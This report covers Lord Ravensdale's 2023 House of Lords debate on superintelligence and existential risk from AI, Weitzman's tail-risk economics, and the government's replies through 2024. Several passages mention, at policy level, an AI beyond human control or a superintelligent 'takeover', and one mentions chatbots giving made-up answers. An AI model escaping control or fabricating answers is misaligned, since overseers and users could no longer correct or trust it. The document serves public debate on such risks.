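# What Lord Ravensdale has asked the UK government about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

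## Who is Lord Ravensdale, and what has he put to the government on AI?

Lord Ravensdale (Daniel Mosley, born in 1982) is a British nuclear engineer and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He sits as a Crossbench peer, so he belongs to no party group. On 24 July 2023 he opened a Lords debate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), raised the possible emergence of a superintelligence, and put one direct question and several proposals to the minister. That debate is his only known contribution on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and no series of tabled questions by him on either subject has been found. Other peers asked the questions on superintelligence that ministers faced in the Lords in the winter of 2025–26.

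### An engineer with a hereditary seat

Ravensdale joined the engineering firm Atkins, now AtkinsRéalis, in 2006. Marketing Nottingham's *The Lord Ravensdale* describes him as an expert in pressurised water reactor systems and nuclear safety, and credits him with successful amendments to the Energy Act 2023 and other laws. In a September 2023 debate, he declared interests as a project director at Atkins, co-chair of Legislators for Nuclear and chair of Midlands Nuclear, according to *Nuclear Energy Debate* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, an independent site that republishes Hansard, the official record of debates. By 2025 he was introducing himself as a chief engineer.

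Most of his parliamentary work is on energy. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* records that he sat on the Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee from January 2024 to January 2025 and has been an officer of the all-party group on nuclear energy. The post that brought him closest to AI was vice-chair of the board of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which he held from October 2024 to April 2026. The office prepares research briefings for both Houses, and his role there did not involve questioning ministers.

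UK Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* page lists his membership as running from 3 April 2019 to 29 April 2026 and also describes him as a current member. Both are correct. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 stay, with by-elections to fill vacancies. Ravensdale inherited his title from his grandfather in 2017 and won a Crossbench by-election in March 2019. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026*, which became law on 18 March 2026, deleted the section of the 1999 Act that allowed this exception. The remaining hereditary peers lost their seats when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April, as the House of Lords Library explains.

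Ravensdale was out of the House for about six weeks. On 12 May 2026 the government announced life peerages for 26 hereditary peers, and *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026) lists him among the nine Crossbenchers. The list also includes Viscount Camrose, the Conservative who had answered him for the government in 2023. Both men reappeared on Parliament's list of members on 12 June, according to a log in *Hereditary Peers given Life Peerages, 2026* (Brooke, 2026), on a forum for followers of the peerage. Ravensdale's new title is Lord Ravensdale of Little Eaton, but the House still calls him by the old one because it is the more senior peerage.

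### What a peer can oblige a minister to do

A peer who tables an oral question gets an answer from a minister in the chamber and can then ask a supplementary question, as can other peers. Ravensdale did this on 7 December 2021, in an exchange on heating and net zero that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale debates involving the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. The minister, Lord Callanan, answered the tabled question with projected emissions cuts for buildings. Ravensdale then asked whether the government planned to regulate embodied carbon, the emissions from making and assembling building materials, and to make reporting of it mandatory. Callanan called this "a very good point" and said the government would work with industry, which commits it to very little.

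A written question works the same way on paper, and Parliament publishes the question with its answer. The usual complaint is delay. In one session from around 2008, peers tabled 5,702 written questions, of which ministers answered 4,107 within the 14-day deadline and 25 were still unanswered when the session closed (Hansard, 2008). The Leader of the House confirmed, in a reply carried by Parallel Parliament, that ministers are individually responsible to the House for what they write. Answers can still contain little information. When Ravensdale asked in October 2025 what assessment the government had made of the case for a medical isotope plant in North Wales, the health minister replied that her department had made no specific assessment.

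A motion to take note, the form he used for AI, gives a peer much more room to argue but less power to make the minister answer a particular point. The House debates a subject, a minister replies near the end, and the House then agrees to the motion, normally without a vote and without deciding anything. *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), UK Parliament's notice of the debate, says that members use such occasions to "draw the government's attention to concerns". The minister has to respond to the debate, but with many speakers and limited time can pass over any single point. A question for short debate is similar, in that a time-limited debate follows the question and ends with a minister's reply.

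Amendments to bills are the strongest tool, since the House can vote to change the law, and Ravensdale often proposes them. In late 2021 he proposed requiring the new Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, to consider climate and environmental goals. He withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to write a sustainability reporting requirement into the agency's framework document. In July 2023 the government had no AI bill before Parliament for him to amend.

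### Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and existential risk

In a briefing for a later debate, the House of Lords Library defines AI broadly as the ability of computer systems to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Definitions of AGI vary, mostly over which tasks count and which people to compare the machine with.

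Superintelligence is the step beyond that. Ravensdale defined it as "something that far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area". Another Crossbencher, Lord Tarassenko, preferred a five-level scale from Google DeepMind in a January 2026 speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). An AI at the first level matches an unskilled person, and a general AI at the fifth outperforms every human, which is the company's definition of superintelligence. Ravensdale's definition is a little stricter, because it requires the AI to outperform humans by a wide margin.

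The government has not adopted either version. When asked about regulating superintelligent AI on 26 January 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that both its definition and whether it is achievable were still under debate (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026).

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. In July 2023, Ravensdale mentioned existential risk more than once and superintelligence once. In his opening and closing speeches, he did not use the term AGI or give a view on it as distinct from superintelligence.

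### The inventory

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held the AI brief from its creation in February 2023 until the Burnham government disbanded it in 2026, a decision reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* lists only one debate, held on 24 July 2023. His motion asked the House to take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks, and possible approaches to regulating it in the UK and internationally. His opening speech put one specific question to the minister and otherwise made proposals. After remarks on the state's computing power and research spending, he asked "what plans there are to scale up the Government's ambitions in this area".

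His written questions are about other subjects. He tabled 19 between September 2024 and January 2026, counting each question once across Parallel Parliament's profile of him, its list of ten questions answered between June 2025 and January 2026, and its *Lord Ravensdale Alert Sample*.

| Subject | Questions | Departments asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel and materials | 7 | Energy |
| Heating and buildings | 5 | Energy, housing |
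| Medical isotopes | 3 | Health |
| Electricity supply | 2 | Energy |
| Midlands railways | 2 | Transport |
| AI | 0 | None |

The last two questions in these lists, answered on 19 January 2026, were about americium, a radioactive element that engineers can extract from used reactor fuel and use to power spacecraft. Lord Vallance, a minister who has also spoken for the government on AI, answered both. Less than a month before the AI debate, the energy department also answered a question from Ravensdale about greenhouse gases from fertiliser production, according to Parallel Parliament's list for that department. His oral questions have ranged more widely, from nuclear-made hydrogen in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Energy* (2021) to a regulator for football in Parallel Parliament's *English Football* (2022). None of the oral questions found is about AI.

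A second archive, Westminster Brief's *Lord Ravensdale*, supports this. It lists 26 sittings under his name from May 2025 to April 2026, and none of the titles is about AI. The subjects include planning, aviation fuel, English devolution, nuclear regulation and armoured vehicles.

The Lords took up superintelligence repeatedly during those months, and because Ravensdale opened the best-known AI debate, he could easily be credited with questions and debates that other peers initiated. Lord Robathan, a Conservative, tabled the written question on the risks of superintelligent AI that a minister answered on 17 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lord Fairfax of Cameron, also a Conservative, asked the question for short debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer,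 asked the oral question of 26 January and initiated the short debate on an international moratorium on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Westminster Brief lists Ravensdale in the committee on the English devolution bill on the day of that moratorium debate.

The negative result is solid for written questions from September 2024 to January 2026. Coverage before that is patchy. It includes his questions to the energy department in 2023, but not all his questions to other departments since 2019. It ends with the answers of 19 January 2026, so it misses any later questions, whether from his last months as a hereditary peer or since his return to the House. Coverage of debates also has a gap. Parallel Parliament sorts debates by department and files Tarassenko's speech on superintelligence under business and trade, so a list for the science department can miss a debate that is plainly about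 AI. Westminster Brief closes that gap only from May 2025. A stray question on AI from, say, 2022 could therefore still exist, but a sustained series looks unlikely because he tends to return to the subjects he pursues. For example, he asked about embodied carbon in the chamber in 2021 and tabled a written question on it in October 2024. The same lists show no comparable follow-up on AI.

### Why the Crossbenchers chose AI in July 2023

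The government's policy at the time was the White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no AI regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, would apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
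- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome and seek a remedy

The principles had no statutory force. The government expected that, after a trial period and when Parliament had time, it would legally require regulators to have due regard to them.

In April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, to build British expertise in the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers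 in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety that autumn. The White Paper relied on existing regulators, each covering its own sector, and did little to address the risk of extinction.

Ravensdale told the House that it was "not just my debate" and that colleagues across the Cross Benches had put in submissions on the same topic. He named Baroness Kidron, a film-maker who campaigns for children's safety online; Lord Harries, a former Bishop of Oxford; and Lord Patel, an obstetrician. He had two reasons of his own for wanting the debate. First, he thought the White Paper had in some respects been "overtaken by events" and that ministers seemed to be rethinking parts of their strategy, so peers could still influence what came next. The second reason was the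 progress of large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. He expected some of them to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be taken for a human in conversation, and he noted that questions about existential risk had resurfaced with them.

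## What did he argue in the debate of July 2023?

Ravensdale argued that even a small chance of catastrophe from superintelligence justified serious public investment now. He wanted much of that money spent on the state's own research, because he thought government could not regulate a technology it did not understand. His motion was about "the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", its risks and its regulation. The sitting is in volume 832 of Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2023), and Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces the whole debate. Ravensdale opened the debate with a ten-minute speech. Another 27 people, including the minister, spoke over the next three hours, and 15 of the 28 speakers were Crossbenchers.

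He started with the benefits of AI, using an example from his own work. His team had to move a nuclear reactor's complete design record, hundreds of thousands of documents, from an old computer system to a new one. The first plan was to have eight graduate engineers copy it by hand. Younger colleagues instead wrote a program that operated the on-screen interface as a person would, which finished the job in months and saved hundreds of thousands of pounds. He expected AI to take over more of this drudgery and make people happier. The example is modest, since the program was ordinary automation and he presented machine learning as the next step. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, later described people whom automation had not freed, including Amazon workers in Coventry who earned £10.50 an hour and were held to targets they could never know.

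### The argument from tail risk

Ravensdale granted that there had been "much hyperbole" about AI risk, but he drew on climate economics to argue for taking the risk seriously. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had made what Ravensdale called a "very elegant argument" for spending heavily to guard against the worst cases of global warming. Ravensdale wanted Parliament to treat "the potential emergence of a superintelligence" in the same way and "invest appropriately".

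The argument depends on how fast the chance of a disaster shrinks as the disaster gets bigger. With a thin tail, it shrinks at least exponentially, so the very worst cases hardly matter. With a fat tail, it shrinks more slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that not knowing the true distribution can be enough to produce a fat tail. If future losses follow a bell curve of unknown width, researchers can estimate the width only from past observations, very few of which are extreme. When they account for every width consistent with the data, the resulting curve looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails.

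His second step is that losing a pound hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In Weitzman's model, this extra suffering grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the disaster's probability falls only as a power of its scale. The suffering grows faster than the probability falls, however much data researchers collect. The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future is therefore infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

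A simpler calculation, which is not Weitzman's, illustrates the effect of a fat tail. Suppose the chance of a loss above x is 1/x, for x of 1 or more. One loss in ten is then bigger than 10, and one in a thousand is bigger than 1,000. If any loss above M is counted as M, the expected loss is the sum of these chances over every level from 0 to M. The stretch from 0 to 1 contributes 1, because the loss is always at least 1, and the stretch from 1 to M contributes the natural logarithm of M, for a total of 1 + ln M. In a thin-tailed comparison, the chance of a loss above x falls exponentially, as e^−(x−1).

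| Cap on the loss (M) | Expected loss, fat tail | Expected loss, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 2.0 |

An analyst can stop counting the thin-tailed risk at 10 and miss almost nothing. With the fat-tailed risk, the total keeps growing without limit as the cap rises, though slowly, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase. Growth is much faster in Weitzman's result because he also weights each loss by how much it hurts.

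Weitzman did not think anyone should act on an infinite number. To get a finite one, he set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to the value that a society places on its own survival. Nobody knows that value, and the result depends heavily on it. In one of his examples, the value is about 1,000 times consumption and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 1 in 200. Avoiding the catastrophe would then be worth about 83% of everything people consume. Weitzman thought the direction of the policy advice was clear but its size was uncertain. Ravensdale's summary, that the theory gives a rationale for "investing large amounts of money today", is slightly firmer than Weitzman's own conclusion.

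### Does the main objection carry over to AI?

The Yale economist William Nordhaus was Weitzman's chief critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem holds only if the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thought absurd. Weitzman's assumptions imply, for example, that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20 or much smaller, whereas real societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when prevention is extremely expensive.

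Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail is enough only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He did not find such a tail in climate change. Evidence from prehistoric climates put a ceiling, though a high one, on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail. Weitzman (2009) had already replied to the earlier version in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics, and pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of formula for human welfare.

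Only part of this applies to AI. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, but a society that puts any finite value on avoiding it has no reason to spend without limit, so the infinite stakes don't carry over. Ravensdale's speech didn't depend on them, though, because even a modest probability of an enormous finite loss can justify a lot of spending.

The evidence about climate does not apply to superintelligence, which has no prehistoric record from which to derive an upper limit. In Weitzman's terms, AI is a case with little prior knowledge and few observations, where tails are fattest. This makes the danger hard to dismiss and equally hard to quantify. In 2009, Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of seven possible catastrophes that might each deserve their own analysis. He judged none of them nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted that this judgement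 was based on little more than intuition.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies, which is more awkward for Ravensdale. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their severity is no reason to spend money on them. A case for AI funding therefore needs the further claim that the money would make the worst outcomes less likely. Ravensdale wanted his research body to start solving AI safety problems and also to give Britain a "unique competitive advantage". Tail risk supports only the first aim, and could count against the second if the competition speeds up development that nobody knows how to control.

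He also borrowed the idea of a "radically uncertain world" from Lord King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay. They doubt that people can put useful probabilities on this kind of outcome, whereas Weitzman's method requires them. Ravensdale did not try to reconcile the two approaches.

### How other peers weighed the danger

The House of Lords Library's (2023) briefing for the debate put existential risk last in a list of 15 risks from AI. Most speakers ranked it about as low, if they mentioned it.

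Lord Fairfax was the exception, and gave his whole five minutes to the possible extinction of humanity. He said that two decades of effort had produced no agreed way to control an AI more intelligent than people. He asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its designers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. A 5% chance is not remote, so his argument does not depend on a theory of fat tails. It does depend on whether expert estimates of this kind are at all reliable, which he did not discuss.

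Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, spoke straight after Ravensdale and warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present risks and opportunities. Her committee was about to study how large language models would develop over the next three years. She did not rule out the longer-term danger and worried about "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control". She disagreed with Ravensdale mostly about what deserved attention first.

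Two peers doubted that AI posed an existential threat. Lord Giddens, a sociologist and Labour peer, did "not wholly agree" with researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, arguing that science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace. Lord St John of Bletso, a Crossbencher, saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks, and called general AI a theoretical concept. Neither point weakens Ravensdale's argument much, because he was asking the House to prepare for something that did not yet exist, and St John's reassurance applies only while the focus remains on narrow AI.

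Lord Rees offered a better challenge. He was then Astronomer Royal and had helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he took such risks seriously. But he feared a superintelligent "takeover" less than growing dependence on connected networks, whose failure could bring down electricity, satellite navigation or the internet and cause breakdowns that spread around the world. That is also a tail risk, but it could happen without superintelligence. Engineers also have some smaller network failures to learn from, which makes it a more tractable target for the funding Ravensdale wanted.

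### Cortés, and what government does not understand

Ravensdale used the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to illustrate how sudden the change might be. He said the Aztecs had lived for thousands of years with little change until the sails of Hernán Cortés appeared on the horizon in 1519, and that within months a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. He feared "a version of the white sails of Cortés on our own horizon" in the coming decades.

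The comparison fits the history only loosely. The Aztec empire was about a century old. A force made up mostly of Cortés's indigenous allies took its capital in August 1521, more than two years after he landed and after a smallpox epidemic. The comparison still works as a warning that a small, unfamiliar party can overturn a much larger society. It does not help anyone judge how likely that is with AI. But Ravensdale drew from it only the fairly limited conclusion that the country needed regulation and could not leave the private sector to "get on with it and hope for the best".

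He found it harder to say what kind of regulation was needed. He told the House that government "cannot effectively regulate something that they do not adequately understand", and doubted that ministers or any peer present had a fully thought-through plan. He proposed researching and regulating at the same time, and learning by doing, because the pace of AI left no time to do one and then the other. Climate change unfolds over decades or centuries, he said, while AI was moving at "breakneck speed". Weitzman had made a related point, that slow catastrophes leave more chance to learn and correct course.

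Several peers agreed that ignorance about AI was the problem. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, quoted an AI entrepreneur who called the field "a giant bag of black magic tricks". Fairfax wanted governments to get far more information about the technological frontier and said that the public interest far outweighed commercial secrecy. That points to a different remedy from Ravensdale's. A state can learn about AI by building it or, much more cheaply, by making companies disclose what they know.

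### The proposals

His main proposal was a public research organisation for AI, modelled on ARIA, the research funder whose founding Act he had tried to amend in 2021. He suggested calling it "ARIA-AI", though he would also have accepted more money and an AI focus for part of ARIA itself. While that Act was going through Parliament, peers had debated giving ARIA a set mission like that of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Ministers preferred to let ARIA choose its own goals, and Ravensdale thought AI was a reason to reconsider that decision. He wanted the new work to have ARIA's freedom of action because he believed it needed top-class people and agile management. He said that putting it inside a government department or a traditional research body was "simply not going to work". He noted that Tony Blair and Lord Hague had proposed a similar body, a national laboratory for AI,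 in a recent report.

Ravensdale called research and regulation "different sides of the same coin". Lord Harries, one of the Crossbenchers who had applied for a debate on AI, praised the speech but disagreed on this point. He thought research and regulation were separate functions, though they had to stay close together. His model was the regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research, on which he had once served. A group of leading scientists there watches for new developments and reports to a committee that considers the legal and ethical implications. Harries feared that a body devoted to innovation would sideline the ethics, and he wanted a central body with a clearly different focus. He has the better argument, since an organisation that exists to produce breakthroughs is badly placed to judge whether they should go ahead. Ravensdale could still answer that regulators need colleagues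 who build the technology, and the two men largely agreed on that.

Ravensdale then turned to computing power. The government hoped to reach exascale computing, meaning a machine that performs at least 10^18 calculations a second, by 2026. He welcomed this but said it would let the entire British state train "only one GPT-4 scale model four years after" OpenAI did. He gave no source for this claim, which may come from the Blair–Hague report he had just mentioned.

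The four years are about right, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. "Only one" is harder to check, because OpenAI has not published how much computing the training took. Outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 calculations, which would take an exascale machine about 230 days at top speed. Training runs usually manage between a third and a half of top speed, so the job would take between 15 and 23 months. On that estimate, Ravensdale was right or close to it. However, engineers normally rate exascale machines on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, and AI training needs less precision. Modern AI chips can do lower-precision arithmetic perhaps ten times faster, which would cut the job to between seven and ten weeks. His claim is therefore reasonable as a pessimistic case, but a machine with the right chips could have trained several such models a year.

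He also said in the same passage that DeepMind had an annual budget of about £1 billion before Google acquired it, which looks like a mistake. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when it was a small start-up, and spending on that scale came years later. He may have been thinking of DeepMind's merger with Google's other AI laboratory in April 2023. His broader point, that serious AI research costs far more than Britain was used to spending, does not depend on the date. It led to his one direct question to the minister, about plans to scale up the government's ambitions.

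He was cautious about regulation itself. He called the White Paper "pretty sensible" and suggested that ministers should "as a minimum" put its five principles into law in the near term, to give regulators stronger powers. He described a new research organisation, initial powers for regulators and funding for them all as the "bones of an AI Bill".

This list is mild for a speech that began with superintelligence. It does not include licensing powerful models, limiting their training or making testing compulsory. Fairfax asked for more, including third-party audits, incident reporting and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI and spoke for the Liberal Democrats, dismissed the White Paper as "toothless exhortation" and wanted rules that applied across all sectors. He pointed out that some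 uses of AI fall under no regulator at all. Ravensdale's minimum would not have closed that gap, because putting principles into law would not create a regulator for those uses. Clement-Jones, not Ravensdale, asked the minister whether Britain needed to regulate before AGI arrived.

The Conservative Lord Udny-Lister thought the government already had the balance right and feared that "layman legislators" would suppress innovation. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, argued that clear signals of coming regulation would help companies plan with more confidence. Ravensdale agreed with Browne in his closing speech, citing Clement-Jones's remark that regulation can stimulate innovation.

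### The closing speech

Ravensdale spoke again briefly after the minister. The discussion of risk, and Fairfax's speech in particular, had reminded him of a conversation with his eight-year-old son. After hearing the good and the bad about AI, the boy had said, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy. I think we would be all right". Ravensdale thought adults should sometimes reflect on the wisdom of children. This was the closest he came to endorsing a halt, but he did not propose one. Lord Skidelsky, a Crossbench economic historian, had told the House about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and St John had said he did not believe a moratorium was possible.

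Ravensdale spent most of his remaining time on the international problem. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, had described nations as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by pressing ahead with AI, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Skidelsky had argued more bluntly that no state has an incentive to stop funding AI that promises a military advantage, and that nobody pauses in the middle of a race, so "the race itself has to stop". Ravensdale thought international co-operation was the only way to manage the problem, and saw very little of it.

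Ravensdale asked how nations could break the dilemma down and find common interests. In answer, he cited the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's survival. He quoted its appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the manifesto helped to start decades of contact between scientists on both sides of the Cold War, but the arms race continued for another thirty years. Watson had at least argued that states had a reason to co-operate, because uncontrolled AI would threaten China, Russia and Iran as much as Britain. Rees had asked how Britain could help to set up rules that are enforceable worldwide, when large companies can move between jurisdictions to escape them. Ravensdale endorsed that aim but did not suggest how to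 achieve it.

He said he looked forward to the government's autumn summit and to the King's Speech, where he hoped for an AI Bill "or at least some concrete steps forward". He also wanted Parliament to have a much greater say. The House then agreed to the motion.

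## How did Viscount Camrose answer him?

Camrose answered Ravensdale's one direct question by pointing to money the government had already set aside, and he did not take up most of the proposals. According to UK Parliament, he was Minister for AI and Intellectual Property. He spoke before Ravensdale's closing speech, so he could not reply to its points about the prisoner's dilemma and the King's Speech. He had 17 minutes to answer 27 people, less than 40 seconds each, and asked peers to write to him if he missed anything. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he names Ravensdale three times: when thanking him, when discussing the need for better evidence about trustworthy AI, and when discussing computing power.

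| What Ravensdale wanted | What Camrose said | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to scale up the government's ambitions | The government had earmarked £900 million for exascale computing and an AI research resource | Whether it would go any further |
| A public research body for AI, modelled on ARIA | The Foundation Model Taskforce had £100 million of initial funding | Whether to create such a body |
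| Investment to match the tail risk of superintelligence | The risk was hard to quantify, and the government should consider it and address it "where appropriate" | How much to invest, and what would make action appropriate |
| The five White Paper principles in law | The principles set out what responsible AI should look like | Whether and when they would become law |
| An AI Bill | The government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed" | Which steps, and what would trigger them |

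Lack of time may explain some of the gaps, but Camrose still gave a definite answer on copyright, firmer than anything he told Ravensdale about regulation. He told peers that copying works to extract data from them is an infringement unless a licence or exception permits it.

### What the money was to buy

Ravensdale had taken the exascale machine into account and asked what more the government planned. Camrose replied by citing the £900 million that ministers had already earmarked in March for that machine and the AI research resource.

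Camrose mentioned the research resource, but he could have given a better reply by explaining what it would add. It was to be a pool of computers for AI researchers, better suited to training models than a machine built for scientific simulation, and Ravensdale had left it out of his estimate of one GPT-4-scale model. Camrose was more specific in October, when Lord Patel asked about computing power for AI in healthcare. By then the government had confirmed an exascale system for Edinburgh and a supercomputer for Bristol, and Camrose called the £900 million an initial commitment (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

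The sum was small by Ravensdale's own benchmark, the £1 billion a year he attributed to DeepMind. Even if the government spent the whole sum in the three years to 2026, it would come to £300 million a year, mostly for machines rather than the top-class people he wanted to recruit. Camrose also told Lord Bilimoria, another Crossbencher, that the government had invested about £2.5 billion in AI since 2014. That averages less than £300 million a year, and past spending is weak evidence of future ambition.

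The taskforce came closer to what Ravensdale had proposed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which gave it unusual standing. But it was part of government, and Ravensdale had warned against putting the new work inside a department. He had also envisaged his proposed research body working alongside the taskforce. Camrose did not explain why the taskforce might be enough without that body.

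Camrose gave a fuller answer on money four months later, though not to Ravensdale. On 28 November he told Baroness Stowell's committee that the Autumn Statement had added another £500 million for computing (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023). The taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and would receive about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all, provided it could show that its work was worth the money. This was an increase on the July figures, and it would have answered the question if Camrose could have announced it then.

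The institute's job was to test advanced models, support safety research and share information with other countries, not to build a British rival to GPT-4. Stowell asked whether the state should have its own large language model. Camrose saw the advantages in principle but wanted to wait for evidence, and said the new computers would keep the option open.

### Superintelligence as a risk that is hard to measure

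Camrose gave "super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" as an example of a risk that is hard to quantify. In Weitzman's theory, that difficulty is itself a reason to spend money, an argument Camrose neither disputed nor accepted. Near the end of his speech he noted "stark warnings from AI pioneers" about AGI, adding "however uncertain they may be".

Camrose argued for safety on the grounds that if the government did not deal with significant risks, the public would not trust AI and the country would miss out on its benefits. That is a good reason to tackle biased decisions and chatbots' made-up answers, both of which he mentioned, but a weaker reason to prepare for superintelligence, since a catastrophe that has never happened does little to put people off using AI.

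In July Camrose promised that new central functions in government would "identify, monitor and respond to AI risks", including existential risks, a point he credited to Lord Fairfax. In October he said that the central risk function now existed. He told Stowell's committee in November that it scanned for emerging risks with a focus on "where we are with today's technology". Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official beside him, said that it considered all AI risks, but she did not know its budget. The AI Safety Institute, which tested the most advanced models, was a more substantial response to Ravensdale's concern than the central functions.

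### Understand first, or regulate while learning?

Ravensdale and Camrose's main disagreement became clearer on 24 October 2023, when Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, a Conservative, asked how the government planned to monitor and control AI. Lord Clement-Jones then called for proportionate regulation. Camrose replied that regulating would be premature because nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough. He said early rules could create needless friction for businesses and fail to protect against dangers that had not yet emerged.

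Ravensdale had started from the same lack of understanding and concluded that government should regulate while it learned. Camrose's objection is strong against detailed technical rules for systems that nobody has built, but much weaker against Ravensdale's minimum, which was to put the five principles into law. The government had written those principles to be adaptable and was already asking regulators to apply them.

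Camrose did not oppose binding rules in principle. In the same exchange, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked why the government was relying on voluntary guidelines for big technology companies. Camrose welcomed the voluntary agreement the White House had secured but said it "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He did not explain how to do that without regulating prematurely.

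The King's Speech in November contained no AI Bill, and a government official admitted that there were no plans for AI-specific legislation (Research Professional News, *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*). On 14 November, Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour peer, asked whether Britain would follow the new American executive order on AI. Camrose again began his answer with the White Paper (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

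Camrose went further when he gave evidence to Stowell's committee two weeks later. He conceded that the White Paper's tone, though not its substance, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. When the Bishop of Leeds asked about mandatory safety tests, Camrose said that the government had no philosophical objection to legislation but that the necessary evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world. He gave no timetable, but suspected that "there will inevitably come a point" when both regulators and companies would face binding requirements. Until then, the government would rely on voluntary commitments from the largest AI laboratories to hand over their models for testing. The bishop asked what would happen if a company refused to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said that if the company was breaking no existing rule, its refusal would be evidence that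 the government needed to regulate quickly.

On 4 December, Lord Browne of Ladyton asked when the government would legislate following the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks that countries had agreed at the November summit. Camrose again gave no timescale. Browne called the policy "masterly inactivity", and Camrose defended it as an adaptive model that did not leave Britain behind anyone, according to Parallel Parliament (2023).

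In the same exchange, Baroness Stuart of Edgbaston, a Crossbencher, asked whether government had the skills to regulate AI. Camrose said that when the taskforce began, senior officials had a combined three years of PhD-level experience in AI safety, and that the total was now 150 years. This was his best answer to Ravensdale's worry about ignorance in government. It also made waiting harder to defend, since one reason to wait had been a lack of expertise, which the government was quickly correcting.

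### The case for binding measures in 2024

In early 2024 the government published its response to the White Paper consultation, and Camrose began to describe what binding rules might cover. He did so at length on 22 March, in the debate on a private member's bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who wanted to create an AI authority and put the White Paper's principles into law. Camrose expressed reservations about the bill, but he said the government anticipated "having to introduce a statutory duty on regulators", after a trial period, to have due regard to the principles (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

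That was the government's answer to Ravensdale's minimum request, but it came eight months late and was given to someone else. It added little to what was already in the White Paper. Camrose disagreed with Ravensdale on timing because Camrose wanted to test the principles first.

Viscount Camrose went further than the White Paper in what he said about the most capable general-purpose models. He said that every country would eventually need to legislate, once people better understood the risks of such systems, and that the government was discussing possible binding measures with experts. A written answer on Parallel Parliament that spring said that these measures would make developers follow the principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and that the government would give an update by the end of the year.

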